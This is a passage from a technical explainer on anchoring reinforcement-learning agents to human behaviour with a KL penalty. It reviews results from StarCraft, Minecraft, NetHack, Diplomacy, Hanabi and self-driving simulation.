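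This is strong evidence that the anchor helps when training is limited. The experiment used one map and one match-up, with both sides playing the Protoss race, and stopped after 10^10 steps. AlphaStar's learners processed roughly 50,000 steps per second, so that is a little over two days of training, whereas the final program trained for 44. An unanchored learner might have caught up later or stayed stuck. The 44-day run doesn't show which, because it kept the penalty on throughout.

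The small experiment also left out the exploiters. Adding them to the fully anchored version raised its rating from 1,540 to 1,824. Like the KL penalty, exploiters force the main program to deal with varied strategies, so the penalty may matter less when they are present. The choice of test opponents could also have favored the anchored versions. All of them came from training that began with the human imitator, and some followed hand-picked strategies. That is a sensible test for a program that will play against people, but it might underrate one that had found a very different way to play.

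### Did the anchor hold AlphaStar to human strategies?

On Battle.net, the game's official online platform, the imitator alone rated above 84% of players, and the final AlphaStar above 99.8%. The final AlphaStar was rated 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, the game's three races. By the same method, Dario Wünsch, a professional player who worked on the project, was rated 6,334. AlphaStar was close to professional strength, while AlphaGo Zero had far exceeded it in Go. The anchor may partly explain this difference, but AlphaStar also had to play through a limited camera view, which lowered its performance.

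The clearest sign that the anchor suppressed some behavior is how AlphaStar used its controls. It could select units anywhere on the map and could target locations outside the camera view more accurately than a person can. Vinyals and colleagues note that it didn't seem to exploit these abilities, "because of the human prior". The anchor discouraged the use of a potentially useful advantage that no human player has, but the designers had little reason to regret this because they wanted a fair match.

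AlphaStar's strategies were less obviously human. Diego Schwimer, a professional player, called its play "unimaginably unusual" in DeepMind's announcement, and another professional, Grzegorz Komincz, said it had developed strategies different from those of human players. Both had advised the project, so their views are not independent, but they suggest that the penalty left room for new strategies.

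The penalty didn't guarantee variety either. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, examined recordings of AlphaStar's games against people and found that when both sides played Zerg, AlphaStar built only four types of unit besides workers and support units. When they tried to reproduce AlphaStar's training at a much smaller scale, with the human anchor included, their agents repeatedly settled on one of two early attacks within a few days.

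TStarBot-X, which Han and colleagues later built at Tencent, shows that the quality of the anchor matters. AlphaStar's imitator reached the Diamond league, but TStarBot-X's could lose to players in the lower Platinum league. Han and colleagues argue that holding the main program close to such a weak player kept it from improving efficiently. For the last 15 days of a 57-day run, they added a second KL penalty, applied only to the first four minutes of each game, toward the program's own version from the previous training period, about 12 hours earlier. The program then improved markedly faster, and its final version beat two Grandmaster players by 7 games to 0 and 4 to 1. However, the penalty toward the human imitator remained in the training objective, so this doesn't show what would have happened without it.

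### Removing the penalty in Minecraft

OpenAI found an even stronger effect in Minecraft, where players explore a randomly generated world, gather materials and make tools from them. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a program to play with the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls at 20 frames per second. Collecting a log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, even when the player is already facing a tree. A policy that randomly pressed the attack key half the time would succeed about once in 10^18 attempts.

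Baker and colleagues began with about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft video. The videos didn't record which keys the players pressed, so a second network, trained on about 2,000 hours of play by paid contractors, inferred the keys from the images. The main network learned to imitate the play in these labeled videos, then trained further on videos of the early game. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The program had 10 minutes to make the pickaxe, which usually takes a proficient player more than 20.

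| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from random weights | Almost no reward; never collected logs reliably |
| From the early-game imitator, no KL penalty | Stalled at logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |
| From the early-game imitator, with KL penalty | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

People given the same goal obtained these last three items in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes, so the program trained with the penalty beat them on two of the three. Without the penalty, the program learned to collect only the four items that the imitator could already obtain.

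The likely reason is forgetting. The imitator had seen videos of people smelting iron, for example, but never got far enough in the game to do it. Reinforcement learning improves the early steps by changing the same network that holds these unused skills, so they can disappear before the program reaches a situation where they earn a reward. Baker and colleagues used the divergence D(h‖π), a direction well suited to preserving such skills. The penalty also replaced the bonus for random behavior that designers often use to encourage exploration. When the program had no reason to prefer one action to another, it acted as people do, which is much more likely to lead somewhere new than pressing keys at random.

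Baker and colleagues also found that a coefficient that was too large stopped the program from pursuing the reward, while one that was too small didn't protect its skills. So they started at 0.2 and multiplied the coefficient by 0.9995 after each of about 4,000 rounds of training. By the end it was about 0.027, roughly a seventh of its initial value, so they weakened the anchor without removing it. They don't report a comparison with a constant coefficient.

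Each version had only one training run, and the version without the penalty needed a lower learning rate. At the standard rate it didn't even learn to collect logs, so its reported result is the best of five rates. Part of the penalty's benefit may therefore have been that it allowed larger updates without ruining the network. Still, the version with the penalty obtained diamonds while the version without it never made a wooden pickaxe, and that gap is too large to attribute to tuning alone.

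### A test of the forgetting explanation

If the anchor works by preventing forgetting, it shouldn't have to be based on human play. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of penalty in NetHack, a game set in a randomly generated dungeon. The anchor was a network trained to imitate AutoAscend, a program with hand-written rules. The network scored about 5,000 points. Fine-tuning it with ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse, but adding a KL penalty toward the original network raised the score to over 10,000.

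The imitator rarely left the first level of the dungeon, so early training took place almost entirely there. When Wołczyk and colleagues started the game on the fourth level instead, the versions with the penalty did consistently better than the one without it. This suggests that the penalty had preserved skills the program wasn't yet using.

The same penalty failed completely in two other tasks, the video game Montezuma's Revenge and a four-stage task for a simulated robot arm. In both, the original network had trained only on the later stages, so the penalty made the learner copy untrained behavior in the early ones. Wołczyk and colleagues then applied the penalty only to situations from the original training. This worked in both tasks, and the robot completed all four stages 80% of the time. An anchor can therefore block exploration in the parts of a task where the original network performs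 poorly, even if it helps exploration in other parts.

### Large games without human examples

Other programs have mastered complicated games without a human anchor, but their designers often found other ways to make exploration easier. OpenAI Five, which beat a professional team at the game Dota 2, learned by self-play. According to Vinyals and colleagues, it used hand-crafted rewards, a restricted choice of characters and some hard-coded behavior. Straka and colleagues trained their Generals.io program in seven days on four GPUs with only a win-or-loss reward, but they too needed to make the start easier by placing the two bases close together.

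Minecraft offers a closer comparison. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, which learned to collect diamonds without human data or staged training. It learns a model of how the game responds to actions, and it practices inside that model. Every trained version found diamonds, each using one GPU for nine days, whereas the main imitation stage of Video PreTraining alone used 720 GPUs for about as long.

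This shows that human examples aren't necessary for finding diamonds, but DreamerV3 had an easier version of the task. It had a simpler set of actions and 30 minutes per episode instead of 10. It also used a block-breaking setting that removed the need to hold down a key for a long time, which was what made logs so hard to collect in OpenAI's experiment. How much an anchor helps exploration therefore depends partly on how hard it is to find a useful action by chance with the given controls.

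Its successor, Dreamer 4, returned to mouse-and-keyboard control and a human anchor. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it entirely from recorded human play, with a KL penalty toward a frozen imitator. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long episodes, compared with 11% for an imitator built on Google's Gemma 3 model, and obtained diamonds in 0.7%. It also outperformed its own imitator and reached the same items faster, so the penalty left considerable room to improve on the copied behavior.

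## Diplomacy: when the other players are human

In StarCraft and Minecraft, human examples helped programs find strategies that they might also have found with more computing power or easier controls. In the board game Diplomacy, human examples provide information about how the human players will behave, which programs can't get from more self-play.

Seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Each turn, the players write orders for their units in secret and reveal them at the same time. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that the game's design prevents anyone from winning without help. Players therefore have to form alliances, even though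 only one of them can win.

The programs described here play "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players can't talk and signal their intentions only through their orders. If nobody wins, a player's score is the square of their number of centers divided by the sum of those squares for all players. Seven equally good players therefore average one seventh each, or 14.3%.

### Superhuman against one opponent, weak among six

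*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2021) describes DORA, a program that learned entirely through self-play. A player often has more than 10^20 possible sets of orders, so a network proposes a few candidates for each player. DORA then searches among these for an approximate equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by deviating alone, and training moves the network's proposals toward it. To find orders the network would never propose, DORA also makes random changes to the orders of neighboring units and keeps those that do better.

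The researchers first tested DORA on a popular two-player version, France against Austria. Five leading players, including the one ranked first on the site webDiplomacy, played 26 games against it and could practice as much as they liked beforehand. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, the harder side. Its overall average was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck in its random choices.

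In the seven-player game, DORA did well only among copies of itself. The table shows the score of one program playing against six copies of another. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) introduced DipNet, which imitates players from more than 150,000 human games. SearchBot, a later program, searches with networks trained on human games.

| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score |
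|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

DORA scored less than half as much as SearchBot against the same six imitators, but SearchBot scored almost nothing among six DORAs. The last two rows are the best evidence of what went wrong. The two versions of DORA were trained by the same method with different random seeds, so they should be about equally skilled, yet each did badly among copies of the other.

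### Why self-play loses its guarantee

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program that plays an equilibrium strategy doesn't need to know anything about its opponent. If the game is balanced, it won't lose on average to anyone. This guarantee no longer holds when success depends on cooperation, because a game can then have many incompatible equilibria. In Diplomacy, for example, two allies may have to agree on which unit attacks and which supports it. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that each choice can be a stable equilibrium, but a player who follows one will fail among players who follow the other.

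Suppose two allies can attack in the north or the south and succeed only if they choose the same place. People choose the south 90% of the time. A program practicing with copies of itself could settle on the north just as easily as the south. It would then succeed every time in training, and no copy could do better by switching. But with a human ally, it would succeed only 10% of the time. More self-play wouldn't help, because those games contain no information about what people do.

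Starting from human play helps, but self-play can gradually undo the benefit. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a program that began with networks trained on human games. It did best when a frozen network of this kind proposed the candidate orders throughout training, much like an action filter. This version scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, but 28.4% after 300,000. A version whose proposals changed during training scored only 18.6% after 300,000 updates.

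During training, the filter kept the program's games relevant to human opponents. Limiting the program to the frozen human network's proposed orders in the test games as well made it weaker, and its score at 50,000 updates fell from 36.3% to 25.7%.

### piKL: a search with a human anchor

Jacob and colleagues, whose anchored tree search had made programs both stronger and more human-like in chess and Go, developed a similar method for games with simultaneous moves. They called it piKL. Each player in the search tries to maximize

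u(π) − λ D(π‖h)

where u(π) is the player's expected score given what the others do, and the rest is the usual KL penalty toward a human imitator, with λ in place of β.

On each turn, the program takes up to 30 of the most likely sets of orders for each player from the imitation network. It then simulates the turn many times. In each round, every player chooses a set of orders, and the program updates Q(a), the average score that orders a would have earned against the others' choices so far. In the next round, each player's probability of choosing a is proportional to

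exp( [ Q(a) + λ ln h(a) ] / (κ + λ) )

where κ is a temperature that shrinks as the rounds go on. Once κ is close to zero, this becomes h(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), the same formula as for the best policy under an ordinary KL penalty. The difference is that Q now depends on the other players, whose policies are changing in the same way. The search therefore looks for policies that are all best responses to each other once the penalty is included.

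In the example with two allies, an attack is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. With λ at 0.2, the only equilibrium has both allies choosing the south more than 99.9% of the time. The anchor leads the program to the human convention, which it follows more consistently than people do. With λ at 0.1, there is a second equilibrium in which both almost always choose the north, so a program that didn't start from human play could still end up with the wrong convention.

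Jacob and colleagues tested different values of λ in Diplomacy by having one searching program play against six copies of the imitator. The third column shows λ times ln(100), which is how much better a set of orders must be for the program to choose it as often as an alternative that people play 100 times as often.

| λ | Score against six imitators | Lead needed (percentage points of score) |
|---|---|---|
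| 0.1 | 21.1% | 46 |
| 0.01 | 44.2% | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 52.7% | 0.46 |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% | 0.05 |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% | 0.005 |
| No penalty | 46.5% | 0 |

With a strong penalty of 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as well as the imitator did, but it scored less than half as much as the version without a penalty. The best setting, 0.001, beat that version by about 6 points, with a standard error of 1.7 points on each score. The advantage was smaller against a mixed group of programs, where the same setting scored 32.9% and a similar search without the penalty scored 31.3%.

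Even the version without a penalty chose only among orders to which the imitator assigned high probability. The sweep therefore measures the effect of adding the penalty to this filter, and it can't show how much the filter itself reduces performance. The small performance loss from a weak penalty also depends on the opponents being imitators, whose behavior the anchor describes exactly.

### Diplodocus: different anchors for oneself and others

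A single λ both describes how closely other players follow human habits and restricts the program's own play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) separated these functions in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, which presents a program called Diplodocus.

Diplodocus models each player as one of several types, drawn at random. Types with a high λ play much as the imitator does, while types with a low λ concentrate on their score. In tournament games, the search gives equal weight to λ values of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. It computes how players of all these types would respond to each other, then chooses Diplodocus's own orders using a λ of 0.0001. On the first turn it uses 0.01 instead, to produce the variety of openings that people play.

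The researchers also used this search in self-play training and kept the human anchor frozen throughout, so the program learned to value positions as if play would continue in a strong but human-like way. They trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. The names refer only to training, since both used the low λ for their orders in the tournament.

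A simpler approach is to train a program to do as well as possible against the imitator, as the researchers did with BRBot. But the imitator makes more blunders than people do, so a program trained only against it can come to rely on mistakes that a human opponent wouldn't make, and it may misjudge positions that require accurate play. Including low-λ players in the mixture reduces this problem.

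Bakhtin and colleagues compared training methods by entering programs with the same network architecture into games against a varied group of other programs. The average scores from these games have a standard error of 1 point.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| DORA: self-play from scratch | 13% |
| Human start, then self-play | 15% |
| The same, with frozen human proposals in training | 20% |
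| BRBot: best response to the imitator | 18% |
| Diplodocus-High | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% |

Starting from human play added only 2 points to DORA's score, but the Diplodocus versions, which also used human play to guide the search, scored 15 or 16 points more than DORA. This comparison is less important than the test against people, and it may favor Diplodocus because five of the eight programs in the group used the same kind of search.

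### The tournament with people

Sixty-two people, from beginners to experts, took part in a 200-game tournament. Each game had six people and one program, and each of four programs played 50 games. The players knew that one opponent was a program but not which one. The organizers paid them by the hour to give them less reason to collude.

| Program | Average score | Elo | Rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
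| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 181 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 152 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 119 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | −20 | 32 |

The ranking covers people and programs that played at least five games, and its error margins are one standard error. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that these margins are too large to conclude that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or even than BRBot. Diplodocus-High led BRBot by 4 points, with a standard error of nearly 6. Its 14-point lead over DORA is almost three standard errors, which is much stronger evidence of a real difference.

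Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which program had played them. All three thought DORA was weak, mainly because it cooperated badly. One said it misjudged what people were likely to do, and another said it attacked too many players at once. Each expert chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low very weak, while another thought it was very strong and noted "some plays you would not expect from a human player" that were better than what a person would do.

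Such moves were possible because the anchor barely restricted Diplodocus's own play. With λ at 0.0001, it would choose orders that people play a hundredth as often as the alternative if they raised its score by about 0.05 points. Human data still influenced its choices through training and the list of candidate orders, but Diplodocus used the data mainly to predict the other players. The piKL sweep suggests that imitating people closely would have hurt its performance much more.

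### Human conventions as part of the task

These results fit the distinction between proxy and true reward, since a Diplomacy program's score against copies of itself is only a proxy for its score against people. DORA could do very well on the proxy while learning conventions that people don't use. A support order in Diplomacy is useful only if it matches what an ally does, whereas a good move in Go works whether or not the opponent expects it. A program that plays Diplomacy with people therefore has to learn their conventions.

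The right anchor depends on who the other players are. The program with frozen human proposals scored 36.3% against six SearchBots but only 3.2% against six DORAs. Human play would be the wrong anchor if most players were programs like DORA.

People can also change their habits, as Go professionals did after AlphaGo. The tournament gave its human players little chance to do so, because the players were anonymous and couldn't learn a particular program's style between games. That format favored programs that already followed human conventions. Over many games with the same people, a program might teach them a better convention, but it would probably score badly until they adopted it.

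### Hanabi: the same problem without competition

Hanabi is a fully cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They use a limited supply of hints to help each other play cards in the right order. A team can score up to 25 points. Experienced players attach extra meanings to hints by convention, so a partner who doesn't know the conventions can misread the hints.

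Jacob and colleagues found that a human anchor can help even when no human is playing. Their search chose moves on the assumption that the partner would follow a network trained to imitate people. That assumption is correct only if the partner does not also search.

| Average score out of 25 | No penalty | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One player searches | 22.78 | 23.07 |
| Both players search | 19.98 | 23.72 |

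The imitator scored 19.72 with a copy of itself, so almost all the benefit of searching disappeared when both players searched without a penalty. With the penalty, both players stayed close enough to the imitator for each to predict the other, and having the second player search too improved the score. The λ values are larger here than in Diplomacy because the scores cover a much wider range.

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) varied the strength of the anchor during training. Several two-player programs started from the same imitator and trained through self-play, differing only in the weight λ. The training objective gives weight λ to the divergence from the imitator and 1 − λ to the ordinary reinforcement learning objective, so its values of λ aren't comparable with those for piKL. Each program then played 5,000 games with a copy of itself.

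| λ | Perfect games | Games scoring zero | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 143 | 0 | 32.7% |
| 0.01 | 247 | 0 | 43.3% |
| 0.08 | 1,351 | 0 | 57.1% |
| 0.20 | 1,821 | 0 | 63.4% |
| 0.50 | 1,280 | 21 | 66.3% |
| 0.70 | 1,166 | 113 | 66.8% |

Every program scored better with copies of itself than the imitator did with its own. The best average score was 23.42, with λ at 0.13. But the programs with λ at 0 or 0.01 did much worse with the imitator than two imitators did together, because they had learned conventions that the imitator didn't share. The program with the strongest anchor kept some of the imitator's failures, including games that ended with no points.

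That optimum doesn't mean Hanabi requires human conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues note that an earlier self-play method averaged 24.61, so the poor result without an anchor is partly due to how these particular programs learned. The partner in this sweep was also an imitator, which may adapt to unfamiliar play less well than a person would.

Another approach prevents a program from inventing private conventions. Off-belief learning trains a program without human data or arbitrary assumptions about what a partner's actions mean. Dizdarević and colleagues tested it with stand-ins for human partners, trained on more than 100,000 two-player games and then improved through anchored self-play. Off-belief learning averaged 21.04 points, compared with 10.16 for ordinary self-play. A program trained with a KL penalty toward an imitator, but with only a small public set of human games, scored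 12.76.

An anchor based on too little data can therefore be worse than an unanchored training method designed for cooperation with strangers. More human data changed the result. A program trained as a best response to an imitator of the full dataset scored 22.59, though the test favored it because the stand-ins had learned from the same games.

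## Driving: self-play with and without a human anchor

Drivers, like Diplomacy players, depend on shared conventions, and a driving policy trained only with copies of itself may learn the wrong ones. There is also no agreed way to score driving. CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, penalizes running a red light nearly as much as hitting another car, while nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded traffic, does not penalize red-light violations (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*). Designers therefore have to decide what to reward, and anchoring the policy to human behavior can make up for some of what they leave out.

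Cornelisse and colleagues trained the same driving policy with and without a human anchor, so their results are the most direct evidence of the anchor's benefits and drawbacks.

### An experiment that changes only the anchor

Their simulator takes its roads, starting positions and destinations from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of nine-second traffic scenes from American cities. During training, one policy controls up to 32 cars, cyclists and pedestrians in each scene. Ten times a second, each one observes its own state, its neighbors within 50 meters and the nearby road, then chooses how far to move and how much to turn. Limits on acceleration and steering rule out impossible motion. The reward depends only on reaching the destination without colliding or leaving the road, with no terms for speed limits, lanes, following distance or comfort.

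The anchor imitates the driver of the vehicle that recorded each scene. Other cars' movements were less useful because the sensors measured them less accurately. An anchor trained on 200 scenes, or 30 minutes of driving, reaches its destination on its own without an incident in only 37% of test scenes. With 30 hours of data, it succeeds in 67%.

In self-play, the penalty is 0.075 times D(h‖π), applied in the situations the learner gets into. This direction of the divergence discourages the learner from dropping common human actions. Both versions trained for the equivalent of about 63 years.

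For the main test, the policy controlled one car in scenes not used in its training, while all other road users followed their recorded paths. Replayed cars can't react, so they sometimes drive into the test car from behind. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore separately counted at-fault collisions, in which the test car was moving toward a vehicle in front of it.

| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Off-road | Arrived without incident |
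|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation only | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

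### Fewer collisions, more off-road events

An anchor made from 30 minutes of driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data hardly lowered them further. The collisions also became less severe, as measured by the change in velocity at impact, a strong predictor of injury that Waymo uses in its safety reporting. The risk of serious injury rises substantially when this change exceeds 15 mph, which happened in 23.3% of the unanchored policy's collisions and 2.0% of the anchored policy's. Combined with the collision rates, these shares imply roughly 50 severe collisions in 10,000 scenes without the anchor and about one with it, though the second number is too small to be precise.

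The overall score, the share of trips without an incident, shows almost none of this improvement. With 30 minutes of human data, the collision rate fell by 0.7 percentage points, but the off-road rate rose by 0.8. Whether that trade was worthwhile depends on how dangerous the off-road events were, which the study doesn't measure. An event counts as off-road if any part of the car crosses the road edge, so it could be anything from a clipped corner to a serious crash.

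The extra off-road events probably come from flaws in the anchor. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the human drivers' own actions, rounded to the choices available in the simulator, the car left the road in 1.2% of scenes, which is close to the anchored policies' rate. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) shows the same pattern more clearly. That earlier study used the same direction of KL divergence and also 30 minutes of human data, but its replayed human actions left the road more than 12% of the time. The anchored policy did not copy most of these errors, but its off-road rate rose as the penalty increased.

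In unseen scenes with replayed traffic, the human anchor reduced collisions from 27.3% to 14.7% and raised the share of cars that reached their goals from 67.4% to 76.3%, but off-road events rose from 7.0% to 9.3%. When the policy controlled every car in the training scenes, the anchor brought the cars' paths about 60% closer to the recorded ones, while the share that reached their goals fell by only about one percentage point.

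Collision rates were much higher in 2024 partly because Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained on only 200 scenes. The later study used up to 50,000, and its results suggest that varied roads and starting positions matter more than the anchor. On 200 especially busy test scenes, increasing the training set from 10 scenes to 50,000 reduced the unanchored policy's at-fault collision rate from 46.2% to 4.9%. Adding a 30-minute anchor to the larger training set reduced it to 2.6%. The scenes record where road users started and ended up, so they still contain some human information, but far less than a record of how people drove.

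Anchoring to a poor imitator can increase total collisions. The 10-minute anchor predicted the exact recorded action 23% of the time, compared with 36% for the 30-minute anchor, and the resulting policy had more collisions in total than the policy without an anchor. It had fewer at-fault collisions, however, which suggests that the policy often put itself where replayed cars would hit it.

### Was the lost speed worth having?

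The anchor also made the cars slower, increasing the average trip time by 68%, from 3.8 to 6.4 seconds. Whether that makes the policy worse on the road, as it would in a game, depends on why the unanchored cars were so fast.

The reward has no term for speed, but training discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, and each step lasts a tenth of a second. Arriving after 3.8 seconds is therefore worth 0.99^38, or 0.68, and arriving after 6.4 seconds is worth 0.53. Suppose a crash replaces the +1 for arriving with −1 at the same moment. To save those 2.6 seconds, a learner without an anchor should then accept a crash risk of up to 11%, far more than a passenger would, because 0.68 × (1 − 2 × 0.11) is still about 0.53.

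The human drivers in the recordings took up to nine seconds to cover the same distance, so even the anchored policy drove faster than people. The unanchored policy drove through narrow gaps and swerved around replayed cars, while the anchored one kept a longer distance and yielded at intersections. Most of the speed lost to the anchor therefore seems to have been excess speed that a flawed reward encouraged, which the anchor partly corrected. Some of it might have been useful, since passengers value their time. To find out how much, researchers would need to compare the anchored policy with an unanchored one whose reward weighted both time and risk sensibly.

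In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view of the reward. They point out that driving simulators often reward cars only for arriving and then remove them from the scene, which encourages unnatural acceleration. Their anchor was a large imitation model trained on the whole Waymo dataset, and they used the usual KL direction, D(π‖h). They also tried rewarding the car directly for actions the anchor gave high probability. The table shows how realistic the driving was on Waymo's own measure (higher is better) and how far the cars strayed from the recorded paths.

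| Training signal | Realism | Average distance from recorded path |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.70 | 14.4 m |
| Goal reward and reward for likely actions | 0.69 | 21.1 m |
| Goal reward and KL penalty | 0.73 | 4.1 m |
| KL penalty and safety penalties, no goal reward | 0.74 | 4.7 m |

The last row shows that the cars no longer needed a reward for reaching the goal, because the anchor already kept them moving as people do. The second row looks surprising, since rewarding likely actions ought to make driving more human. Splitting the KL divergence into two sums explains it:

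D(π‖h) = Σ π(a) ln π(a) − Σ π(a) ln h(a)

Subtracting the second sum, as a KL penalty does, rewards actions that are likely under the anchor. The first sum is smallest when the policy spreads its choices, so penalizing it preserves variety. Without that penalty, the reward for likely actions pushes the car toward the most common action in each situation. If 60% of people go straight at an intersection and 40% turn, that reward is highest when the car always goes straight, while the full KL penalty is lowest when the car matches the 60–40 split.

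A car trained without human data can also be too slow. Waymo researchers found this in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu et al., 2022) when they trained with a reward that only discouraged collisions and leaving the road. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco to compare imitation, reinforcement learning and a mixture of the two. All the versions below were trained on the hardest tenth of the recorded scenes. A failure means colliding or leaving the road, and progress is the distance traveled along the route relative to the recorded driver's.

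| Training | Failures, all scenes | Failures, hardest 1% | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 3.6% | 5.8% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 2.5% | 4.2% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 5.6% | 4.3% | 71% |
| Reinforcement learning and imitation | 2.8% | 2.6% | 88% |

Lu and colleagues found that adding imitation to reinforcement learning made the car both faster and safer. In Cornelisse and colleagues' study, the human anchor slowed the car because the reward encouraged haste, whereas Lu and colleagues' reward gave no credit for progress. In both studies, the human data moved the car's speed closer to that of human drivers. When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, the car covered much more of its route without a major loss of safety, so a better reward could provide part of the anchor's benefit.

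The mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning scored about 10 percentage points lower on progress than pure imitation, but it failed half as often as behavioral cloning in the hardest scenes. In ordinary scenes, the better of the two imitation methods was slightly safer than the mixture. Reinforcement learning was most useful where human examples were scarce. This was possible because the mixture's imitation term applied only to recorded situations, and in any other situation only the reward guided the car. The penalty in the self-play study, by contrast, applied everywhere, even where the anchor had no relevant human driving to imitate.

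### Replayed traffic is only a stand-in for people

All these results come from simulation, and replayed traffic doesn't react to the car being tested. A person would brake for a car that pulled out early, but a replayed car keeps going. Driving like the recorded driver therefore helps a policy in the test even when different driving would be equally safe around real people. Lu and colleagues saw this when they examined 40 failures of their mixture and 40 of the stronger imitation method. In 15 of the mixture's failures, compared with 6 of the imitation method's, a replayed car hit the test car because the test car was no longer where the recorded driver had been.

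The at-fault rule removes many of these cases but not all of the bias. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested their policies in traffic that follows simple rules and slows for a car ahead. The results below are for policies trained on 50,000 scenes and tested on the 200 busy scenes, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

| Human data in the anchor | At-fault collisions, replayed traffic | At-fault collisions, reactive traffic |
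|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |

The anchor helped less when the other cars could react. With three hours of data, the difference from the unanchored policy was too small to be meaningful. Reactive traffic is no better a substitute for people, because the rule-following cars keep to the center of their lanes and don't negotiate as people do. Still, the comparison suggests that the main test overstates the benefit and the real advantage over an unanchored policy may be closer to a quarter or a third than to two thirds.

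Cornelisse and colleagues also trained a policy directly among replayed drivers. Its at-fault collision rate was 0.2% to 0.3% in that traffic, lower than the anchored policies achieved, but 0.8% to 1.2% among copies of itself. A low collision rate with replayed traffic can therefore come partly from adapting to cars that never respond. Training with copies doesn't always help, though. In *DriveZero* (2026), a policy that controlled up to ten other cars during training performed about as well as one that controlled only its own.

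Measures of realism can misjudge how well a policy drives. Chang and colleagues describe a scene in which the recorded driver turned into a parking lot and their simulated car drove straight on, without crossing a curb. The car got a low score for staying on the road under Waymo's measure because it hadn't followed the recorded path. Repeating apparent collisions that are only sensor errors can also raise a program's score. In the study by Cornelisse and colleagues, the pure imitation model had the highest realism score, 0.755, compared with 0.725 for the anchored policy and 0.680 for the unanchored one, but its at-fault collision rate was more than twice the anchored policy's.

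Cornelisse and Vinitsky say that only real-world driving can truly show whether a policy is compatible with human drivers. As an intermediate step, they suggest letting people drive alongside the policy in virtual reality. People could then respond to what the policy does, as they could to the program in the Diplomacy tournament.

### Writing human conventions into the reward

Another approach specifies good driving in the reward and uses no human driving data. The largest example is GIGAFLOW, built at Apple. Its policy drove 1.6 billion km in simulation on eight maps, which were resized, skewed and flipped for variety. It beat the best specialized programs on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, another benchmark based on recorded traffic, without training on data from any of the three benchmarks. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed the policy's 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes and judged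 only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

The reward has nine terms, and several of them describe conventions that an anchor would otherwise supply:

| Terms | What they encourage |
|---|---|
| Goal, velocity, time step | Reaching destinations and keeping traffic moving |
| Collision, off-road | Avoiding crashes and staying on the road |
| Comfort | Gentle acceleration and braking |
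| Lane, reverse | Driving forward, centered in the lane and in the right direction |
| Stop line | Stopping at red lights |

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward minimalistic, while Cornelisse and colleagues cite it as an example of laborious manual tuning. Both descriptions are partly true. The program chose the weights of the terms at random for each road user and gave them to the policy as input, so the result didn't depend on finding one perfect combination. Some simulated drivers were cautious and others ran red lights, so the policy learned to handle both. But people still had to think of the terms, and anyone who uses the policy has to choose weights for it.

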